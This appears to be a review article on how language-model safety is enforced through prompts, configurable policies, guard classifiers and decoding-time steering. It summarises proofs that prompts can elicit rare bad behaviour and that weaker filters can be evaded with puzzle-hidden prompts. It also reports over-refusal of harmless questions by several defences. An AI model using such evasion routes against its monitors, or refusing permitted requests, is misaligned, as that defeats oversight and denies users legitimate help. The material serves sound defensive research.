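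Pan and colleagues list CoSA under "simple prompt engineering", among methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Changing the safety config does leave them unchanged, but CoSAlign first fine-tunes the model to follow such configs. A developer who copied a safety config into the prompt of an ordinary Llama model should expect a score closer to 0.182 than to the fine-tuned model's 0.408.

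### Later work on configurable models

Si and colleagues address the danger of a bad config without relying on a human reviewer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, PACT, on two levels of policy. During training, the model learns a fixed global policy that covers critical risks such as child safety and violent extremism. PACT checks every request against this policy first. If it finds no critical risk, it applies the operator's policy, which assigns one of three actions to each type of content: comply, redirect the user constructively, or refuse. Operators can therefore loosen some rules but are not supposed to be able to loosen the global ones.

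Si and colleagues report that PACT followed operators' policies better than the other models they tested. However, they left out CoSApien's 21 partly allowed prompts, which CoSAlign handled worst, because automatic judges could not score them reliably.

A model may also follow a written policy better without extra training if it spends more computation on each answer. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested existing models on 1,500 prompts and 103 written specifications covering safety and general behaviour. Its method, ALIGN3, has the model reflect on the specification and revise its answer before giving it, which improved results by up to 11.89%. The models still had significant room for improvement, and many had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

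### Guard models that read the policy

Developers can also train a separate guard model to apply a policy, leaving the main model unchanged. An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy, not from the policy's text, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different design, in which the model takes a policy written by the developer and the content to classify. It reasons through the policy in text that the developer can inspect, then gives a verdict, and the developer decides what to do with it. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and start using it the same day. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences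 for teens*, 2026).

The design comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI rewarded it during training for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. In areas such as biology, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's recent launches.

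OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) shows what the training adds by comparing gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss, the general model from which it was fine-tuned. Each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model of the same size. For the smaller pair, the figures were 43.6% and 32.1%. The gains were much smaller on two public test sets, between two and five points.

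The report also lists weaknesses. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the guard. The guard's written reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. In a chat test where users tried to get the model to break an instruction in its system prompt, the larger guard resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for plain gpt-oss. OpenAI does not recommend the guard for chat, but the result is a reason for caution when the content under review may contain instructions.

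### What independent tests found

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding outside test of such guards. It used 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, and each model had to name every rule that a conversation had violated. Policies at the easiest level contain about 16 rules, which a model can check one at a time. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, which brings the average to about 29 rules. The hardest level expresses rules of this kind in invented terms that the policy defines, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

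The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules. "Rule by rule" means the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already collected for it.

| Model and procedure | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
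| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, rule by rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The guard almost never succeeded on a whole policy with exceptions, but it came fairly close to GPT-5.5 when it could work rule by rule. Its main difficulty was therefore combining rules. A developer can reduce this difficulty by splitting the policy up, but that requires many more model calls. Some mistakes were more basic. Models matched a keyword without checking who had said it, and even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or only attributed it to someone else. Models also applied exceptions based on one suggestive phrase, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not hold.

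These scores probably understate how useful the guards are. The average conversation violated about six rules, and a guard fails if it misses any of them, but it needs to find only one to block the conversation. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the labels by majority vote, although experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler yes-or-no decision. Its guard is a further-trained version of Qwen3Guard, which normally works with fixed risk categories. The training data included pairs with the same recorded behaviour but different policies, so the guard could not get both right by ignoring the policy. The 4-billion-parameter version classified 89.3% of cases correctly on the paper's own test, up from 59.0% for Qwen3Guard at that size. It scored 71.8% on DynaBench, a test from the developers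 of DynaGuard. DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% on DynaBench and 64.1% on the *AdaGuard* test. Each guard scored 16 to 17.5 points lower on the other developers' test than on its own developers' test, which is a large gap for a product meant to accept any policy.

Policy wording also causes problems during training. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) had a language model write stricter and looser versions of the same rule. A stricter version did not always lead a classifier to catch more unsafe conversations, so they kept only pairs that passed a statistical test. Their model reads a config and scores answers, and other models can learn from those scores. It reached an F1 of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench. F1 combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of violations it catches. *PolicyShiftGuard*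 (2026) found similar sensitivity in guards for images. One existing guard had an F1 of 62.5% on one group of policies and 39.5% on another.

It is less clear that a model needs training specifically on safety policies. In *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.5 beat every specialised guard on average, although it is a general model. *AdaGuard* (2026), from an unrelated project, compares smaller models. It reports an overall F1 of 90.3 for its own guard, which has only 4 billion parameters, 90.5 for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, and 90.3 for Gemma-4-26B, a general model with no guard training. Specialised training may therefore mostly be a way to get the same accuracy from a model that needs less memory. These results don't show that prompts are enough for a base model, because Gemma and GPT-5.5 have both been trained extensively to follow instructions.

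Specialised guards may have a clearer advantage when the alternative is a working model policing itself. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a policy in agents' prompts did not reliably prevent violations. A trained guard cut the attack success rate by 40–44% relative to the prompt alone and rejected fewer harmless actions.

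## The case that controlling the input cannot be enough

Supporters of prompting and supporters of policy training disagree about what a model must learn first, but both expect the input text to govern its answer. Other researchers doubt that any input text can do this reliably, especially when a user is working against it. Pan and colleagues partly share this doubt. When introducing methods that act during decoding, they remark that developers cannot deal with all undesired behaviour beforehand, and they expect later stages to generalise better. Their own evidence is one small experiment. The more ambitious arguments are mathematical, and each depends heavily on its assumptions.

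### How context can bring back a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. A model's training documents include both decent and vicious writing, so they split its probability distribution into a well-behaved component $P_+$ and an ill-behaved component $P_-$:

$$P(s) = \alpha\,P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

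Here $s$ is a whole text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model receives any input. In a well-aligned model, $\alpha$ is tiny.

Reading a text changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, once the model has read $s$, the odds that its next sentence comes from the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\Pr(- \mid s)}{\Pr(+ \mid s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

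The last fraction measures how much better the text fits the ill-behaved component. A sentence that is twice as probable under $P_-$ as under $P_+$ doubles the odds. These factors multiply from one sentence to the next, so their logarithms add up. If each sentence supplies $\beta$ units of evidence on average, then after $n$ sentences

$$\log(\text{odds}) = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \beta n$$

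With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and each sentence supplies 0.5 nats. The odds start at 1 to 999, which is −6.9 on the log scale, and they are even after $6.9 / 0.5 \approx 14$ sentences. Now add a safety prompt that cuts the weight a hundredfold, to 0.00001. The log odds start at −11.5 and reach zero after about 23 sentences, so the safety prompt has added about nine. These are the resulting probabilities that the next sentence comes from the ill-behaved component:

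| Sentences read | Without the safety prompt | With the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 12.9% | 0.15% |
| 14 | 52.3% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 18.1% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.8% |

The safety prompt makes a very large difference at 14 sentences and a fairly small one at 25. Another hundredfold cut would add only nine sentences.

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and suppose that the ill-behaved component always has an average score of $\gamma$ or worse. If $\alpha$ is above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, however small $\epsilon$ is. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

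$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Because the prompt length that suffices to produce a behaviour depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, a few sentences may be enough even for a behaviour that almost never appears unprompted. A second theorem covers models with a safety prompt, for which the sufficient length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the safety prompt but stays finite.

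The 0.5 nats in the example is illustrative. Nobody can separate the two components in a real model, so Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\log(1/\alpha)$ by comparing Llama 2 models with copies fine-tuned to show the opposite behaviour. They put $\beta$ between 5 and 20 nats per sentence and $\log(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30. The ill-behaved component therefore had a weight of less than one in 60 million, but each sentence carried far more evidence than in the example. For Llama-2-13b-chat and a behaviour labelled "agreeableness", the estimates implied that the behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result. A default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Wolf and colleagues tested attitudes and opinions, which are much milder than help with a crime.

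The split into two components is always possible, so the theorem depends on assumptions about what the components are like. The ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after every prompt, and the two must remain distinguishable so that each further sentence provides more evidence. Every sentence must also have a true behaviour score. The formula gives a sufficient prompt length, but a shorter prompt might also work, so the theorem cannot show that a safety prompt forces an attacker to write more, although the experiment suggests that it does.

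The theorem also gives no special reason to prefer training to prompting. It applies to any model with fixed weights, including one trained to refuse, unless the training completely removed the ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. They base this on their estimate of $\beta$, which was five times higher for the tuned model than for the base model.

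Methods that act after the input stage do not automatically escape the problem. One common technique has the model write $n$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one. According to another of their theorems, this adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ to the sufficient length. If $\beta$ is 0.5 nats per sentence, choosing among 16 answers would add between five and six sentences. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the model's internal calculations as it runs, but they did not analyse these methods and so have not proved that they work.

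### What a prefix can change inside the model

A different argument starts from how the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text. In each of its layers, components called attention heads determine how much each position in the text should draw on the others. A head gives every position $j$ a score $e_j$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the information stored at those positions.

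Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked what happens to these weights when a developer puts something in front of the user's text. Without a prefix, the weight on a content token is $A_j = \exp(e_j)/Z_C$, where $Z_C$ is the sum of $\exp(e_j)$ over the content. A prefix adds its own sum, $Z_P$, to the denominator:

$$A'_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{Z_P + Z_C} = (1-\lambda)\,A_j, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

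A system prompt shrinks the attention weight on every word of the question by the same factor. In the question about cleaners that make toxic gas, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "toxic", 0.3 on "gas" and 0.1 on "cleaners". If the system prompt takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and "toxic" still counts twice as much as "gas". The prompt moves the head's output towards its own content, but it cannot make the head attend more to "cleaners" than to "toxic". Training can do this because it changes the parameters that produce the attention scores.

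Petrov and colleagues proved the result for prefix-tuning, which inserts learned vectors at every layer. Prefix-tuning is more powerful than prompting because a prefix can mimic any text prompt, while many prefixes correspond to no text. The result therefore covers ordinary prompts too. They conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a completely new task. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters was sometimes enough to learn such a task, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the limit.

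This holds for one layer at a time. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix in a lower layer changes the inputs from which higher layers compute their scores. The weights on the user's words can therefore shift in higher layers, even though no single layer reorders them. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes altered attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes altered them more. It attributes the weak performance of prefix-tuning to another cause. The idea that a prompt can only pull in one direction is therefore too simple for a whole model.

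Other theoretical work supports the broader claim that prompts have limits. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe a prompt as evidence that a pretrained model uses to infer its task. On this account, some target tasks can be performed optimally only if the weights are changed, whatever the prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prompts made of ordinary tokens and prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers by switching between prompts of reasonable length. A prompt much shorter than the task usually adds little, and a much longer one can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions.

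Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt's performance on known examples carries over to new ones if the number of examples is larger than the prompt's length, leaving aside smaller factors. A developer who tuned a 1,000-token safety prompt on 50 test cases would not have this assurance. However, Yu and colleagues' experiments are minimal, and they cite opposing theorems in which a specially constructed transformer can do almost anything when given the right prompt. Those theorems assume weights chosen to suit the prompt, whereas developers have to work with the weights they are given.

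For safety, much depends on whether the desired behaviour is new to the model. Refusing a plainly malicious request probably isn't, since base models are trained on text containing countless refusals. In that case the results of Petrov and colleagues are compatible with the optimistic view, and even help to explain why a prompt like URIAL's works. The results are more worrying for policies that require unfamiliar distinctions. Even GPT-5.5 failed most of the time on the invented terms in *SafePyramid*, perhaps for this reason, but that test was not designed to reveal the cause.

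### A filter weaker than the model

A filter in front of the model avoids both of these arguments, because it can stop a request before any component or attention head processes it. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter with less computing time than the model is good enough, because someone can easily produce harmful prompts that such a filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones.

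"Cannot distinguish" has an exact meaning in cryptography. For every sufficiently fast filter $g$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[g(x_{\text{harmful}}) = 1] - \Pr[g(x_{\text{harmless}}) = 1]\right|$$

is so small that it makes no practical difference. A gate that blocked 90% of these harmful prompts would also block about 90% of the harmless prompts that resemble them. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because both rates move together.

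The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but take a certain amount of time to solve, even with many computers. Cryptographers have candidates for such puzzles and good reasons to trust them, but no unconditional proof. Developers normally make a filter smaller and faster than the model it protects, to keep down cost and delay, so a prompt can hide its meaning in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

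The theorem proves that such models exist, but does not show how closely any commercial model resembles them. It also does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, although running one would roughly double the cost of each request. A separate and more immediate problem is that existing guard models miss many requests that involve no cryptography.

Ball and colleagues also show that filtering the finished answer is intractable in some settings, which complicates the case for intervening after the input stage. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot secure it, whether they check the input or the output, and that a system's judgement cannot be separate from its intelligence. Their argument for building safety into the model supports training more than it supports output filters.

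### How much the worst case matters

A defender of prompting can accept all of these theorems and still use prompts. The theorems establish that bad inputs exist, or that some tasks are out of reach, but they don't estimate how often a customer of a home-care service will send such an input. The mixture model even suggests that ordinary use makes bad behaviour less likely. If each sentence of a friendly conversation supplies 0.5 nats in favour of the well-behaved component, ten sentences lower the odds of bad behaviour from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 148,000. Wolf and colleagues find a similar effect when a user pushes for bad behaviour too gently, because the model's own decent replies become part of the context and make it harder to mislead.

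This is a good reply where the danger is accidental, such as a careless question or a clumsy answer. A prompt that cuts the rate of harm by three quarters is worth having in those cases, even if some unlikely text could undo it. The reply is much weaker when someone is searching for that text. An attacker can try thousands of inputs and use the one that works, so the average rate of harm over ordinary requests is a poor guide to the risk. The two cases can also overlap, because an agent that reads web pages for an honest user may come across text that an attacker put there.

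The theorems therefore rule out guarantees, and they leave the size of the benefit to experiment.

### The survey's experiment

Pan and colleagues compared the stages on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model. They picked one method for each stage and added SafeDecoding to represent fine-tuning. They used 456 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, 500 adversarial ones from SafeEdit covering nine kinds of unsafe content, and 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA.

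| Method | Stage, according to the survey | AdvBench, defended | SafeEdit, defended | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | – | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| URIAL | Before decoding | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | During decoding | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | After decoding | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |

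The methods barely differ on AdvBench, because the unprotected model already resisted all but one of its requests. They differ clearly on SafeEdit, where URIAL stopped 145 more attacks than the unprotected model but still let 167 through, compared with 11 for SCANS and 10 for RA-LLM. Pan and colleagues attribute URIAL's weaker result to its reliance on only three examples.

The false refusals complicate the ranking. Of the 753 harmless questions, RA-LLM refused 272 and SCANS refused six, while the model without any added method refused 38. The stage is unlikely to explain these results, because the two later methods had the most and the fewest false refusals of the three.

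The methods differ in much more than the stage at which they act. SCANS steers the model's internal activations, and its developers built it specifically to reduce needless refusals, so its low refusal rate on harmless questions may simply reflect that goal. Pan and colleagues also took AdvBench and TruthfulQA from the evaluation of SCANS, which may favour it. The comparison may have put URIAL at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues wrote it for base models and here it ran on a model that already refused some requests.

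Two of the labels are also doubtful. RA-LLM appears under post-decoding, but it also changes the input, because it randomly drops parts of the request and checks how the model responds. SafeDecoding appears under fine-tuning, but *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) describes it as a decoding-time defence that uses a fine-tuned copy of the model. Moving it to the decoding-time group would give that group false refusal rates of 0.80% and 54.44%, a wider spread than the one between the stages.

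Counting refusals by keyword is also a problem on TruthfulQA, where a good answer often has to contradict a common misconception. URIAL's long, careful answers may have matched more keywords than the plain model's. This could explain part of the rise from 5.05% to 15.94%, but the published figures don't show how much.

A fair comparison of the stages would apply the same safety rules in the prompt, during decoding and as a check on finished answers, on several models and at the same false refusal rate. Testing several methods at each stage would show whether the stages differ by more than the methods within them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and call the experiment an illustration. It shows convincingly that a short prompt can be much weaker than other defences against attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat, but the claim that later stages generalise better, though plausible,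 remains untested.

### Steering the answer while the model writes it

There is still good reason to expect later stages to help, because they have more information. A prompt is set before the answer begins, but a method that acts during decoding can respond to the answer's first few words. This matters because safety training often affects mainly the opening of an answer. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that once an attack gets a model past its usual refusal phrase, the model tends to continue with the harmful content.

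SafeDecoding and its successors use a second model, the expert, which has had extra safety training. At each step, software compares the probabilities that the main model and the expert give to a token, and moves the first towards the second:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y_t) = p_{\text{main}}(y_t) + k\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(y_t) - p_{\text{main}}(y_t)\big)$$

Suppose the main model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.70 and a refusal 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.05 and 0.90. With $k = 0.9$, the compliant opening falls to about 0.12 and the refusal rises to 0.83. With $k = 0.1$, the compliant opening is still more likely, at about 0.64 compared with 0.27 for the refusal.

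Choosing $k$ is difficult when the expert is much smaller than the main model. When Wang and colleagues paired a 1.1-billion-parameter expert with Llama-2-13b-chat, a high $k$ worsened the larger model's answers to mathematics problems, and a low $k$ gave too little protection. They solved this by tracking how often the two models agree. Agreement was clearly lower on harmful requests, particularly near the start of the answer, so the system gives the expert more influence when agreement is low. No input method can use this signal, because it does not exist until the model begins to write.

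Such methods are also hard to move from one model to another. The formula subtracts two probabilities for the same token, so both models need the same vocabulary. Pan and colleagues note that this often restricts decoding-time methods to models of one series, and that developers cannot use them on closed models. Methods that steer activations need a direction worked out separately for each model. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, say that this preparation leads to poor generalisation across models. They describe this known difficulty to motivate their own method, not as a measured result.

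Shen and colleagues reduce the work by training only the smallest model in a family as an expert to guide the larger ones, but they still needed separate experts for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. In several attack scenarios, Qwen3-8B was already close to the maximum safety score without the expert, so there was little left to gain. The method also depends on a rating made before decoding. The main model rates the risk of the request, and the software sets $k$, which controls the expert's influence, to 0.9 if the rating is above 5 out of 10 and to 0.1 otherwise. If the model rates a harmful request too low, the expert has little influence however the answer develops.

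So decoding-time control may work better than a prompt on unfamiliar requests, but it may transfer less well to unfamiliar models, whereas anyone can at least attach a prompt to any model. The survey's single mark for "generalisation" doesn't show this difference. Every decoding-time method gets a tick, although the survey's text says that these methods depend on a model series.

### Reading the whole exchange

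Companies that run their own models can check both inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a guard that judges the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. An earlier version examined inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss an answer that looks harmless without the question, or a request whose purpose becomes clear only from the answer.

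Reading every exchange with a large classifier takes a lot of computing, so the system runs a lighter check on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Part of the checking uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic reports that the complete system needed a fortieth of the computing of its basic exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. That refusal rate is not comparable to RA-LLM's 36.12%, because most production traffic does not involve sensitive subjects and RA-LLM was tested on an academic question set.

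The probes fit the conclusion of Ball and colleagues surprisingly well, because the probes use calculations that the main model has already done and a weaker outside filter could not repeat. Installing them requires access to those calculations, which only the model's provider has if the model is closed. A developer who rents such a model can only write a system prompt and filter its inputs and outputs.

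## Do rules and examples in the prompt carry over to new requests?

A developer writing a safety prompt can foresee only a small part of what users will ask. Lin and colleagues tested URIAL mainly on single questions and left open how well it would handle harder or less familiar ones. Two 2024 studies examined this question in base models. More recent work examines the opposite failure, in which a safety prompt affects requests its writer never meant to stop.

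### URIAL on an established test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions on subjects such as coding, mathematics and writing. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the requests in Lin and colleagues' own evaluation came from MT-Bench.

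| Base model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Tuned version, first answer | Tuned version, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version only on first answers, and only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. On Llama-3-70B, URIAL averaged 6.40 over both answers, compared with 8.74 for the tuned model.

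These results weaken the claim that URIAL can match tuning when the base model is strong. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's score for first answers rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while URIAL's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. Much of the difference probably comes from better post-training, and if so, URIAL's three examples did not make up for it.

Follow-up questions are the clearest case of a prompt failing on something new. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and GPT-4-Base scored almost three points lower on follow-ups than on first questions. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the lack of follow-ups in the examples caused the drop, so they had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to each example. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's only from 5.55 to 5.68. Mistral reached 6.31 when its prompt included three more two-turn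 examples under a separate heading, and doubling the number of added examples did not help further. Prompt writers can therefore fix some gaps once they notice them, although both models still scored well below their tuned versions.

### What the model takes from the prompt

Part of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always selected the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no prompt, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse with more random token selection, while the tuned model scored about the same under every setting.

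URIAL's written rules made no clear difference on MT-Bench, but its examples did. Zhao and colleagues altered the examples to test what the model was learning from them. When they moved each answer to the next question, Llama-3.1-8B's score with six examples fell from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. When they kept only the answers, the score was 6.98. The model seems to pick up a way of answering from the examples, including ignoring the question if the example answers do.

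Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same kind of examples, taken from a high-quality collection called SkillMix. On first answers, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Only fine-tuning carried over to second answers, which the SkillMix examples didn't contain because they were all single exchanges. Fine-tuning on more examples improved the second answers, while putting more examples in the prompt made the second answers worse than the base model's.

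MT-Bench measures helpfulness, not safety. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print contains no refusals; its examples cover renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and frying a turkey. They mention safety only as a subject for other work. Their results show that a prompt can lose much of its effect as a conversation continues, but not whether safety rules weaken in the same way.

### Copying a refusal

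*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides URIAL's prompt into its written rules, its examples, and the formatting that separates questions from answers, then tests the parts on three sizes of Llama 2 base model. Only one of the three examples in its version of URIAL concerns safety, a question about torturing a friend who stole money. For the safety scores, GPT-4o judged the models' responses to 100 malicious requests from Lin and colleagues' collection.

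They also had GPT-4 write new answers to the same three questions. These are the safety scores, from 1 to 5, with the formatting always in place:

| Added to the formatting | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Rules | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Rules and examples | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Rules and examples with GPT-4's answers | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
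| The same, plus one sentence of refusal | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

When the wording of the answers changed, the 13B model lost 1.11 points and the 7B model lost 1.47. With other formatting, the 7B model's loss reached 2.02 points. With GPT-4's answers, the examples added very little beyond the rules for the two smaller models.

GPT-4's answer to the torture question is not dangerous. It offers the user sympathy, advice against revenge and the suggestion of a calm conversation or a mediator. But it contains no explicit refusal, while URIAL's original answer includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." Huang and colleagues added that sentence to GPT-4's answer and tested again. Of the 100 answers to malicious requests, the number with a perfect safety score rose from 58 to 67 for the 7B model and from 67 to 81 for the 13B model.

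So the smaller models needed to see a refusal, which they then copied. They did not infer from a humane answer that they should decline harmful requests. The refusal sentence recovered only about a quarter of the loss for the 7B model and about half for the 13B model, so other features of the original answer must matter too. Length may be one of them, because with GPT-4's examples, the 7B model's answers to the malicious requests were about three times as long, which gave it more room to say something harmful.

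If a test contains only openly malicious requests, copying a refusal from the prompt can look like good judgement, because refusing is nearly always right. Such a test cannot show whether the model would also refuse a harmless question with similar wording, or recognise a harmful one that resembles neither the example nor the rules. The 70B model was safe with either set of example answers. It may have learned the general principle from them, or the rules alone may have been nearly enough to make it safe.

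The rules are clearly more useful here than they were on MT-Bench. When the prompt had no examples, they raised the 70B model's safety score from 1.74 to 4.43. But adding the rules to the examples made the smaller models less helpful. The 7B model's helpfulness score fell from 4.29 to 4.05, while the 70B model's did not fall.

Prompts could also fail in unexpected ways. When Huang and colleagues gave the 70B model the rules without examples or formatting, 161 of its 200 answers were empty because it had begun repeating the label for a new question. The two smaller models did not have this problem with the same prompt.

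Huang and colleagues then tried URIAL on other tasks. It preserved factual knowledge better than tuning did, and at the two larger sizes it beat the tuned models at using tools. But it did badly on IF-Eval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check. The 7B model averaged 26.5% without URIAL and 20.6% with it, while the tuned model averaged 41.5%. At 70B, URIAL made almost no difference (31.1% against 30.9%), and the tuned model reached 45.5%. Since a safety rule is also an instruction, these results are a reason to doubt that a base model given a few examples would apply an unfamiliar rule exactly.

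### Is the length of the prompt the limit?

Pan and colleagues say that most prompt methods are limited by the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. Their example is Llama-2-13B, which has a window of 4,096 tokens. They add that very long inputs can cause "semantic drift", in which the model strays from the intended meaning.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples stopped improving scores well before the context window was full, which suggests that space is not the main constraint. Mistral-7B-v0.2 has a window of about 32,000 tokens, enough for some 50 SkillMix examples, and Llama-3.1-8B has one of about 128,000, enough for more than 200. Scores for first answers rose initially, then levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and Llama's declined slightly beyond 100. CoSA's developers found that the gains from added examples also faded on a safety task, at about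 15 examples.

The context window was a constraint in 2023, when URIAL's prompt took up a quarter of Llama-2-13B's. Today's windows are far larger, but extra examples of the kind Zhao and colleagues added stop helping well before they fill that space. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, and the best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, as high as randomly chosen examples had raised it, however many were used.

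The plateau may not hold for safety. If the fortieth example taught a model to recognise one rare kind of fraud, an average over 80 general questions would hardly change, but a bank might care about that skill. A proper test would add examples that each cover a different harm, then measure safety on both those harms and others. Neither study did this. The evidence so far suggests that length is not the main limit on general helpfulness, but that evidence is much weaker for safety.

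The worry about long inputs has more support. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including several from late 2025. When a harmful request was stated plainly within 64,000 tokens of other text, the models stayed safe in 95% of cases on average, compared with 100% without the extra text. GPT-5.2 did not get worse, but Gemini-3-flash fell to 55%. When the models had to infer the harmful aim, the average was between 40% and 45%. The models had been trained to refuse, so the results don't measure the effect of a safety prompt. They do show that a model that can take in a long text may not apply its safety rules to all of it.

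### When a safety prompt blocks harmless requests

A safety prompt can also carry over to requests it shouldn't affect. Suppose the home-care service adds a line telling its assistant to put preventing harm before completing the task. The line doesn't mention cleaning products, but it could easily lead the assistant to refuse the question about which ones make toxic gas.

Two sets of test questions are widely used to measure this. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that look dangerous and 200 dangerous ones with similar wording, so a model cannot do well by reacting to single words. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that look unsafe.

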